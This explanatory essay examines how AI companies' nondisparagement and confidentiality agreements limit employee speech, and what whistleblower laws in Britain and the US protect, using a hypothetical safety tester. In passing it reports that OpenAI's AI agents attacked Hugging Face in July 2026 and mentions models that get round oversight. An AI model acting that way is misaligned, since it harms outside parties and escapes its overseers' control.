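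This improves on the July 2024 comments because it covers concerns raised *publicly*, whereas McCandlish had written about welcoming "feedback", and because it is in a document that Anthropic's board approves rather than a forum thread. It does not prohibit nondisparagement clauses, however, so Anthropic can still pay a departing employee not to criticise its management, products or treatment of staff.

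It also does not change confidentiality clauses. Suppose Mara had signed an agreement before July 2024 with terms like Nanda's and an ordinary confidentiality clause. The table compares what she could say then, what she could say after McCandlish's comments if she had not asked for an individual release, and what a new agreement that followed the policy could restrict.

| What Mara wants to say | Original agreement | After the July 2024 comments | New agreement under the policy |
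|---|---|---|---|
| She signed a nondisparagement clause | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| The safety report came out late | Barred | Anthropic will not enforce | Allowed |
| The leaders are careless about safety | Barred | Anthropic will not enforce | Allowed |
| The company underpays its contractors | Barred | Barred | Can be barred |
| Why her job ended | Barred | Probably barred | Can be barred |
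| The unpublished test result | Barred | Barred | Can be barred |

The fifth row is uncertain because the promise covers nondisparagement clauses, while in Nanda's agreement a separate secrecy term covered the circumstances of his leaving. If Mara left over a safety dispute, she would have a good argument that the promise protects her account of it, but the policy's wording does not settle the matter.

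Anthropic retained its commitment on employee agreements during a year in which it gave up a more famous one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and now separates what it will do itself from recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. The introduction to the rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the new governance commitments as similar to the old ones. The change log records four further revisions by July, none of which mentions employee agreements.

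The promise has survived so far, but Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission, as long as Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. If a former employee's severance agreement contradicted the policy, a court would start with the agreement, and she would have to rely on estoppel, as OpenAI's former staff might. Anthropic has also promised to commission an outside review roughly every year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could check the promise about severance terms by asking to see the current severance forms.

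The same policy requires a process for staff to report breaches, anonymously if they wish, and promises to protect them from retaliation. In July 2024, staff could instead take a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei. Participants in the thread objected that someone with a complaint about him would have to take it to his sister. The 2026 policy gives staff more than one choice of recipient. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member, but that member need not be independent of the chief executive.

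Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy later than OpenAI did. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic still had no public policy in November 2025, although it had described its internal rules in a survey response and said it planned to share more soon. It had published a policy by 18 December, and AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, welcomed its commitment to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews.

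AIWI called the policy partial because it covered breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it was unclear how it fitted with Anthropic's internal rules on other misconduct. AIWI also questioned the legal basis for a section that treated internal reports of such breaches as legally protected from retaliation. A company cannot create statutory protection by announcing it, so an employee whose report is not covered by any law has only the company's promise.

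The Information reported that OpenAI later updated its own policy in a similar way. It also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because the protections might expose trade secrets. The companies could support protection in principle and still object to how a particular bill was written. But a law, unlike their own policies, would still bind them if they changed their minds.

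Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed his comments. Because Coxon resigned, Anthropic may never have offered him a severance agreement, so the episode is a weak test of its new forms. It is better evidence that the company tolerates harsh opinions about safety from its own staff, at least when they do not disclose internal test results.

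## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put a lifetime nondisparagement clause in the employment contracts of some of its London staff. They therefore agreed to it before they had seen anything to criticise, whereas OpenAI showed people its clause when they left. The *Washington Post* revealed the DeepMind clause on 3 November 2026. IBTimes' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that the *Post* reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

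Press accounts mostly paraphrase the clause, and Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that the number of people the clause covers is unknown. Outsiders cannot tell whether it exempts reports to regulators, or whether it covers only statements meant to harm the company. The full text of OpenAI's exit agreement, by contrast, is public.

Google had less financial leverage over its former staff than OpenAI did. Its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so people who leave can sell their vested shares without anyone's permission, and no report connects the clause to equity. But Google gave its staff a job in return for the promise, so a former employee could not easily argue, as OpenAI's could, that the promise lacked consideration.

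### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, drew attention to the clause by ignoring it. She joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity through the power grid more efficiently. Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026) reports that, while on maternity leave, she became increasingly troubled by Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. Google has said this work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads.

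When Liguori returned in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. By her account, links she posted to news articles disappeared from internal channels if they contained the word "genocide". In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", although more than 600 employees had petitioned against such a deal. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that Google called the agreement an amendment to an existing contract, and quoted comments Liguori had made to Bloomberg under her own name. She stopped working, used up her sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October.

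The next day *The Intercept* published an interview in which she explained her reasons. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) contrasted her with researchers who had quit other companies because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. Liguori objected to what Google was already doing, though her resignation letter also called racing to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea". She told the BBC that in principle she could never criticise Google, but had decided to do so anyway.

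No executive had yet told staff that Google would not pursue former employees. Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but "being sued by Google is different". In Ette Media's interview *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), recorded days before the *Post* reported the assurance, she said speaking was worth the legal risk and encouraged others to do the same.

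Her case shows that a lifetime ban does not stop everyone from speaking. It is weaker evidence about most of her colleagues, because she had already commented to the press by name while Google employed her and had decided to leave whatever it offered. Someone who hoped to return to Google, or to work for one of its partners, would have had more to lose.

Liguori also worked outside the part of the company that handled the military contracts she criticised. Much of what the public knows about Nimbus came from documents leaked to journalists, and the Pentagon deal was in the news. She could therefore make her main argument without revealing anything she had learned in her job. Her experience is weak evidence of how Google would treat a safety tester with an unpublished result, who would also have to worry about breaching a confidentiality clause.

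Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, also left over the Pentagon deal, and his public account contains more inside information. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. He sent an alternative proposal to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff, but by Turner's account nobody dealt with it before Google signed. Reports connect the clause with London staff, so his contract may not have contained it. No report describes Google suing either of them.

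### Google's response

Two DeepMind researchers resigned in October over the company's military work, which led British colleagues to check their own contracts, IBTimes UK reported. Dozens of employees then joined an internal discussion of the clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that some of them compared it to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*. Dozens of people are a small share of a laboratory that employs thousands, but staff who fear retaliation may avoid criticising a contract where their managers can see it.

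A Google executive told the company's UK staff that it did not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson told the *Post* that Google had recently removed from new hires' contracts the part that extended the ban beyond the end of the job. New hires may still have to avoid public criticism while they work there, which is a common expectation of employees. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "We’ve always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." Google says staff can raise safety concerns through internal channels.

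Google's record is better than OpenAI's in one respect, because nobody has accused it of threatening to take away what a departing employee had earned. Internal channels are also useful because managers can fix problems, while a newspaper can only report them. But Liguori had asked for a discussion inside the company and didn't get one, and the petition had also failed by the time she resigned.

Staff asked Google to remove the clause from contracts they had already signed. One employee told the *Post* that if the company could not enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google had just revised its contract template, so somebody there had noticed the problem and decided to fix it only for future hires. This weakens the more charitable explanation, that Google had copied old terms for years without thinking about them, as companies often do, and had not got round to the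 older contracts.

Breese presents the assurance as Google backing down. That is possible, given the timing, but if Google had never enforced the clause, the executive was only describing its existing practice. Reports also do not show whether the new contracts came before or after the protest. As of early December 2026, Google had announced no change to the existing contracts.

### An assurance compared with an amended contract

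Press accounts word the assurance in three ways. IBTimes and Radar Digital report that Google *does not* enforce the clause against former staff, Breese that it *will not*, and The A.V. Club that it does not *plan* to. Only "will not" is clearly a promise, because "does not" describes what Google has done so far and plans can change.

Suppose Mara, the safety tester, had worked for DeepMind in London under a contract governed by English law. Staff gave nothing in return for the assurance (no "consideration"), so it would not normally bind Google unless the company had put it in a *deed*, a formal signed document. Like OpenAI's former staff, she would have to rely on estoppel, which in England requires a clear promise.

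The leading English case shows how far this protection goes. In 1940 a landlord agreed to halve the rent on a block of London flats because the war had left many of them empty. By 1945 the flats were full again, and the landlord asked for the full rent. The judge, Lord Denning, held that the tenant owed the full rent from the time the flats were full, but indicated that the landlord could not have claimed the unpaid half for the war years. If Google broke a clear promise to Mara, a court would probably protect what she had said while the promise stood, but Google might be able to give notice and hold her to the clause from then on.

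Liguori gave her October interviews before the executive offered this assurance, so she cannot claim that she was relying on it at the time. Her best protection is probably that Google would look foolish if it sued her after telling its staff that it doesn't sue former employees.

An amended contract or a signed release would remove these doubts. The table compares the options for someone who has left.

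| | "We do not enforce it" | "We will not enforce it" | Signed release from the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the clause still in force? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can Google change its mind about future criticism? | Yes | Probably, if it gives notice | Only if she agrees |
| Is she safe for what she has already said? | Not certain | Probably, if she relied on the promise | Yes, if the release covers the past |
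| Can she tell a publisher that no contract stops her criticising Google? | No | No | Yes |

The last row matters because publishers commonly ask authors to guarantee that a book breaks no contract. If Mara wanted to write about her years at DeepMind, she could not honestly give that guarantee based only on what an executive had told a group of staff. She would also need to prove what the executive had said. The UK Supreme Court held in 2018 that a spoken agreement does not normally change a contract that allows changes only in signed writing, and many employment contracts contain such a term.

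For a single interview next week, the assurance may be nearly as good as a release, since Google is unlikely to reverse itself while the press is watching. The difference grows with time because the clause lasts for life. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that new managers would withdraw the assurance, the chance that they would do so within 30 years would be

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

Mara would not necessarily end up in court if that happened, because she could stop criticising Google. But she might then be silent in the year she had something important to say.

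None of this helps her while she still works at Google. The executive's statement was about people who have left, and an employee who criticises the company in public could lose her job whatever happens to the lifetime clause.

Google has made a more formal promise in the United States. During an antitrust case over its search business, the company told staff not to discuss the case, and a union representing some of its workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board. In the settlement, Google told its workforce that it would no longer enforce overly broad restrictions on such discussion, according to the trade news site PYMNTS. The union could complain to the federal agency that oversaw the settlement if Google broke its promise, whereas no regulator backs the executive's assurance to DeepMind's staff.

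### What British law protects

Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a term in an agreement between a worker and an employer void to the extent that it would prevent the worker from making a protected disclosure. Google's clause could therefore be void when Mara reports a crime but still bind her when she complains about the company's politics.

To qualify, Mara must disclose information and reasonably believe both that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of the failings listed in the Act. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. Her belief can be wrong as long as it is reasonable. The failing can also take place abroad and break foreign law, which matters because the company's customers include the Israeli and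 American governments.

Whom she tells also matters. The Act makes it fairly easy to report to an employer, a lawyer or an official body on a government list. The list includes bodies for subjects such as workplace safety and data protection, but Britain has no general AI regulator. To go to a newspaper, she must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, she must not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Unless the failing is exceptionally serious, she must also have told her employer or a listed body first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

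The table applies these rules to things that a former DeepMind employee might tell a journalist.

| Statement | Would section 43J protect it? |
|---|---|
| Google's leaders are careless about safety | Very unlikely, because it is an opinion without facts |
| The safety report came out two months late | Unlikely, unless a law required the report by that date |
| An unpublished test found that the model could help a novice with a dangerous task | Arguable, because it may show danger to people |
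| Google should not sell AI to armed forces | Very unlikely, because it is a moral view about lawful contracts |
| Internal records suggest that a customer used Google's AI to commit a war crime | The strongest case, because it is information about a possible crime |
| The race to build AI agents will do more harm than good | Very unlikely, because it is a general prediction |

The third row is the most relevant to AI safety, and the law on it is unsettled. The Act covers danger that has happened, is happening or is "likely", which an appeal tribunal in 2004 read as more probable than not. A researcher who thinks a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster does not think a disaster is likely in that sense, so Google could argue that the Act does not cover her. She could reply that people exposed to a 5 per cent risk of disaster are already in danger, as passengers are on an aircraft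 with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing. That argument is reasonable, but a court might not accept it.

Liguori's criticism is hard to classify as a whole. Her view that Google's technology would do net harm is an opinion. But she also told Ette Media that staff and an outside consultancy had warned Google that the Nimbus contract could facilitate human rights violations, and that the advice was not to provide AI tools. That statement is information, which counts under the Act even if the listener has already heard it. She had raised Nimbus inside the company, which helps her meet the rules on disclosures to the press. Google could reply that a warning about what a customer might do does not tend to show that anyone committed a crime. A court might protect only parts of an interview, and she would learn which parts only after Google had sued.

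Another DeepMind engineer has brought a claim that may test part of this question. He emailed colleagues and, at the London offices, handed out flyers accusing Google of providing military AI "to forces committing genocide". BHRRC's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal* reports his claims that Google dismissed him unfairly and discriminated against his belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes, and that he was acting as a whistleblower. Google concluded that he had resigned, which he denies, and DeepMind disputes his account. Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) says he also helped organise a petition asking Google to restore its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, which it dropped in 2025. The case concerns his dismissal, not the lifetime clause, but a ruling on whether his flyers were protected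 disclosures would help former staff judge their own position.

Whistleblowers usually have to enforce the Act themselves, at an employment tribunal, after the harm has happened. WhistleblowersUK's *Google UK Whistleblower Case Exposes Systemic Failures in Worker Protections* (2026) argues that the tribunals protect technology workers badly, based on a judgment published that March in a claim against Google by Vicki Woodall, who had reported sexism at the company. One case, described by a group that campaigns for a stronger law, is weak evidence about tribunals in general, but it may still discourage people at Google who followed it from speaking up.

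Former staff have some protection outside the Act. If Google asked a court for an emergency order to stop an interview, the Human Rights Act would generally require it to show it was likely to win at trial. If it sued for damages instead, it would face the usual difficulty of proving how much money the criticism had cost it.

### Proposals to change the law

In late November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was bringing forward changes that would let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak to anyone, even if they had signed an NDA. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026) reports that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who wrote a critical memoir about the company, welcomed the plan in a lecture that week but asked for a broader, retrospective ban. She argued that people inside AI companies need to be able to sound the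 alarm.

Wynn-Williams said she could not discuss her own case. In March 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, persuaded an American arbitrator to order her to stop promoting her memoir, on the basis of a nondisparagement clause in her severance agreement. Meta disputes the book and her legal case. When DeepMind's staff asked for more than an executive's word, they already had this example of a large technology company enforcing such a clause.

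Burnham's plan, as reported, would not help most of them. It covers victims of crime and harassment, but Liguori wanted to criticise a contract, and the two employees who spoke to the *Post* wanted to discuss the risks of AI. Even a wider ban would not affect existing DeepMind contracts unless Parliament made it retrospective, as Wynn-Williams proposed.

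## Confidentiality duties that remained, and the laws that limit them

The 2024 releases covered promises not to criticise but left the confidentiality clauses in force. Google's 2026 assurance to its UK staff likewise concerned only the ban on criticism. A researcher whom OpenAI had released from her promise could criticise its leaders, but she still could not disclose an unpublished test score, quote a manager's message about a launch date or describe an entry in the incident log.

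The line between an opinion and a disclosure is not always clear. If an insider writes that she no longer trusts the company's tests for biological weapons, readers may guess that one of those tests went wrong, and the company could argue that she had revealed this by implication. She also accepted the confidentiality clause when she was least likely to refuse it. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the law and AI think tank LawAI, points out that very few people seriously consider quitting over their hiring paperwork. Companies with no wish to silence anyone may still choose very broad wording as a precaution.

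### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI had written to its former staff. Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees gave their names. The four current employees signed anonymously, as did two other former ones, who evidently still saw some risk in being identified after the company's nondisparagement release. The other two signers were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, then at DeepMind and the only current employee of either company to give his name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

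The signers asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. To give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets are protected.
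4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already granted much of the first request, and Anthropic later put a similar promise in its safety policy. The fourth request goes further because it covers confidential information. The signers accepted that staff should not release such information unnecessarily, and that they should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, they wrote, staff should stay free to raise concerns publicly. OpenAI responded that its employees could already use an anonymous hotline and take concerns to a safety committee of its board.

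An employer could object that the fourth request lets each employee decide when the other processes have failed. If any colleague who disagrees with a decision may publish the messages that led to it, the employer could argue, people will write less honestly, including about safety. The signers could partly answer this objection, since a company could avoid most of these disclosures by setting up the process in the second request. But an employee who lost an argument before the independent organisation might still conclude that the process had failed.

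Some readers complained that the signers offered little detail. The letter mentions no specific model, test or date, and the risks it lists, from entrenched inequality to the loss of control over AI systems, are ones that AI companies had themselves acknowledged, so an outsider could have written most of it. The signers could attach their names and former employers to a general judgement, but their confidentiality agreements covered the evidence for it. Any detail might also have identified the anonymous signers to their managers.

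One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, did give a detail to the press. He told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft disputed this at first and confirmed it after the article appeared. Because Kokotajlo had named a place and a missing approval, reporters could put the claim to Microsoft, and the company had something definite to check. He had earlier refused OpenAI's exit agreement, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He also took a legal risk by speaking to the newspaper, since refusing the exit agreement would not have freed him from confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

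### Why companies keep secrets, and how they enforce them

AI companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could obtain a competitor's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring one employee who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help a criminal or a hostile government reproduce it. Incident logs may contain users' private conversations and the names of staff who made mistakes.

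These reasons apply much better to some secrets than to others, but a confidentiality clause can cover both kinds. The prompts an evaluator uses to draw out a dangerous ability might qualify as trade secrets. The reason a safety report came out late, such as a quarrel between two teams, probably would not, because a competitor couldn't use that information.

Employees who wrongfully disclose trade secrets face civil suits and sometimes criminal charges, and cases against former AI staff have become more frequent. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files. In September 2025, Scale AI, which supplies training data, sued a former employee and his new employer, Mercor. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

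These cases were about business advantage, and none of the three former employees was warning the public about a safety problem. The cases still matter to an employee who wants to give such a warning, because she may copy documents before leaving to prove her account. Until she explains why she copied them, her download records will look much like those of an engineer taking files to a competitor.

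### Three laws compared

Two laws in force limit what a company can do to a former employee who reports a secret, and a bill before Congress would do so too. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* gives the text of the federal immunity from trade-secret claims. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation, gives the text of California's law, and U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is the federal bill.

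| | Trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any individual, so former staff too | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. No mention of former staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A suspected violation of any law | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
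| To whom | Federal, state or local officials, or a lawyer, in confidence. Also a court, under seal | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, a manager, or a colleague with authority to act |
| Contract terms | Protects against trade-secret claims only | Developers may not make or enforce contracts that prevent these reports | No contract can waive the rights it creates |
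| Status in December 2026 | In force since 2016 | In force since January 2026 | Not enacted |

None of these laws protects disclosures to the press. British law does in some circumstances, but a whistleblower usually has to try other channels first.

### The immunity for trade secrets

The immunity in section 1833(b) covers everyone, so a former contractor can rely on it as much as a current engineer can. She can show the secret to her own lawyer before deciding what to do. She must disclose it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". If she sends a test file to the Attorney General and a copy to a reporter, she has immunity only for the first disclosure. The law also does not excuse breaking into a system to get the file.

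Its main weakness is that it covers only liability under trade-secret law. A claim for breaking a confidentiality clause is a contract claim, so a company could still sue a former employee for the same report. Courts sometimes refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce confidentiality clauses against genuine whistleblowers, but LawAI notes that an employee cannot easily predict what a particular court will do.

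The employee would have a good argument that Congress meant the immunity to reach contracts as well. As PolicyRisk explains, employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract that governs the use of trade secrets or other confidential information, and it would be odd to require that notice in a contract that could remove the immunity. The company would answer that Congress knew how to override contracts, as it did in the securities fraud whistleblower law, under which no agreement can waive an employee's rights. The argument has not mattered much so far, because suing someone for reporting a crime draws more attention to the crime.

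An employer that leaves out the notice cannot recover legal fees from that employee in a trade-secret case, or extra damages, which can be as much as twice the actual loss. But the employer can meet the requirement just by referring to a company policy on reporting suspected violations, and a departing employee may never have read that policy.

The immunity's "violation of law" requirement used to be hard to meet for AI safety concerns, because until recently almost no American law required developers to run particular tests. The immunity did not cover an employee who reported only that a company had broken its own safety commitments. California changed this by making some of those commitments legally binding.

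### What SB 53 protects

Under SB 53, a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and whose group earns over $500 million a year, must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework* that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. An employee who sees the company ignore its framework is therefore seeing it break state law, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

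Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety warnings only when the danger is catastrophic, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. They are right about warnings of danger, but the law separately protects reports that a company has broken the law's frontier AI rules, with no such threshold. They say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned the government before the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack may have caused far less than $1 billion in damage. But SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover risks from internal use of its models, including models that get round oversight. If OpenAI had failed to carry out monitoring promised in its framework, a covered employee could have reported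 that failure without showing that the danger was catastrophic.

The enacted law's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI had praised an earlier draft for including contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An engineer who works on training speed and overhears that a test was never run is probably not covered. She would have to rely on an older statute, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a breach of law to the government or inside the company.

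LawAI had warned that the draft banned only rules and policies against whistleblowing, so a company might still have used an individual agreement to prevent it. The enacted law is stronger and prohibits developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting.

It is uncertain whether this helps former employees. The federal bill expressly includes them and SB 53 does not, so a company could argue that its duties ended with the job. Someone hired since January 2026 could reply that SB 53 forbade the company to enter into the restriction, and that an unlawful term does not become lawful when she resigns. She could also point to the section that requires courts to interpret the law liberally. Her argument seems stronger, since a company could otherwise remove the protection by dismissing her, but she would have no ruling to rely on when deciding whether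 to call the Attorney General.

California's law gives current employees more protection. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits it with a secure reporting channel, protection for internal reporting and a duty to post employees' rights in the workplace. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal process, give the person who reported monthly updates on how they are handling the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

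The law also makes it easier to prove the employer's motive, the hardest part of a retaliation case. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Under the SB 53 test, OpenAI would have needed strong evidence for its reason. But harm to children would seldom meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, so she could not have used that test unless the launch also broke the company's frontier AI rules.

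SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's Public Records Act, along with the incident reports that developers must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so a journalist who asks the state for a particular report has no right to see it. Legislators justified the exemption by saying that the reports might contain information that threatened public safety. The Attorney General may pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor or other agencies after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. From January 2027 the Attorney General must also publish an anonymised annual summary that combines employees' reports.

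### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. LawAI traces the bill partly to the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers, and Grassley's office has justified it by citing the "chilling effect" of severance and nondisclosure agreements on people who might report to the government. It would be the first federal law specifically protecting private-sector AI whistleblowers. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the bill to SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure while protecting employers' legitimate interests.

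The bill's most important feature is that an employee could report a serious danger even if nobody had broken a law. But the report would have to concern a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments, argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had responded badly. A company could point to almost any response, such as a meeting or a new working group, and argue that it was appropriate. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. Three of them also wrote the Tech Policy Press article that reported Kokotajlo's equity, and all want the bill to pass. Even under the current wording, employees would have some protection, because they would need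 only a reasonable belief that the conduct qualifies.

Employees could not sign away their rights under the bill, and they could avoid an agreement to go to arbitration first. The bill does not directly ban confidentiality clauses. A former employee sued by her old employer over a protected report would have to argue that the lawsuit was retaliation in the terms of her "post-employment". Gitau and colleagues read the bill as preventing employers from enforcing a confidentiality clause in this way, but only after the employee has made the report. They want to add a ban on agreements that discourage reporting, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

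The case for that addition is that most people never get as far as defending a lawsuit. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found in March 2026 that sweeping agreements deter reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. A ban would burden employers, who would have to review every old contract for wording that somebody might misread, but the burden would be modest for a large AI company with a legal department.

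The bill's remedies also leave a gap for former employees. An employee who won her case could get her job back and receive double back pay and compensation. A former employee has no salary to recover, and is more likely to fear a clawback of her vested equity or exclusion from a tender offer. The bill does not mention equity, so courts might let her claim the loss, or might find the value of a private company's shares too speculative. Engineers at Anthropic have reported median pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it equity, so the uncertainty covers a large part of what they stand to lose.

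The bill also covers only people who receive compensation for work they do for the employer. Gitau and colleagues point out that this could exclude evaluators at independent organisations that test a developer's models under an unpaid partnership. These evaluators might see that the developer had published only the favourable results of their tests, and the developer could cut off their access to the next model if they complained.

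The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee. A year later, the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor still listed the bill's introduction as the latest action (*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of the protections. None of these had become law by late August, and there has been no sign of enactment since. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

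### A test that the company skipped

In the earlier examples, Mara's secret was a test result. Suppose now that the company never ran the test. Mara was an evaluator at a large Californian developer that promises, in its published framework, to test every new model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. In June 2026, managers released a model without this test because they wanted to launch ahead of a competitor. The company's report on the model describes the tests it did run and omits this one. Mara resigned in September. She has no documents and can rely only on her memory of the meetings. She signed a confidentiality clause but no nondisparagement clause.

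| Whom she tells | Does US law protect her? | How the public might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Her lawyer | Yes | It would not |
| The company's anonymous reporting process | Uncertain, because SB 53 guarantees it to employees | It would not |
| California's Attorney General | Probably | The Attorney General sues the company |
| The SEC | Yes, if she reasonably suspects that the company misled investors | The SEC brings a case |
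| A member of Congress | Uncertain | The member makes it public |
| A journalist | No | The journalist publishes it |

The Attorney General is her best choice. The company broke its framework, so she would be reporting a violation of state law and would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. The fact that the test was skipped is probably not a trade secret, but the immunity would protect her if she had to explain how the test works. Her remaining worry is the contract, but she can argue that SB 53 made the restriction unlawful while she was still an employee. If managers had skipped the test in June 2025, before SB 53 took effect, she would have had no breach of that law to report.

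Her report might lead the Attorney General to open an inquiry, and the company might run the test within days to avoid a lawsuit. That would improve safety, but the public might never hear of it, and the annual summary would not identify the company. The penalty would be at most $1 million for the violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the framework rules cover, so the company might prefer to pay quickly. A lawsuit would make the facts public, as happened when the state published its allegations about OpenAI and Hugging Face.

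The federal bill would give Mara limited protection. No federal law required the test, so she could not report a breach of federal law. She would have to describe a substantial and specific danger, but the test was meant to show whether one existed. If the previous model had come close to the company's danger threshold, she could reasonably argue that releasing a more capable model without the test was a failure to respond to such a danger. If the previous model had shown nothing alarming, her case would be weak. Gitau and colleagues propose covering breaches of state AI laws, which would solve this problem for her.

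The Constitution protects members of Congress, unlike the other officials, from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a senator could describe the skipped test on the Senate floor. Mara's own protection is less certain because SB 53 allows reports to "a federal authority", and a court might not count a single senator as one. The federal bill names members of Congress, so it would protect her report if her information qualified.

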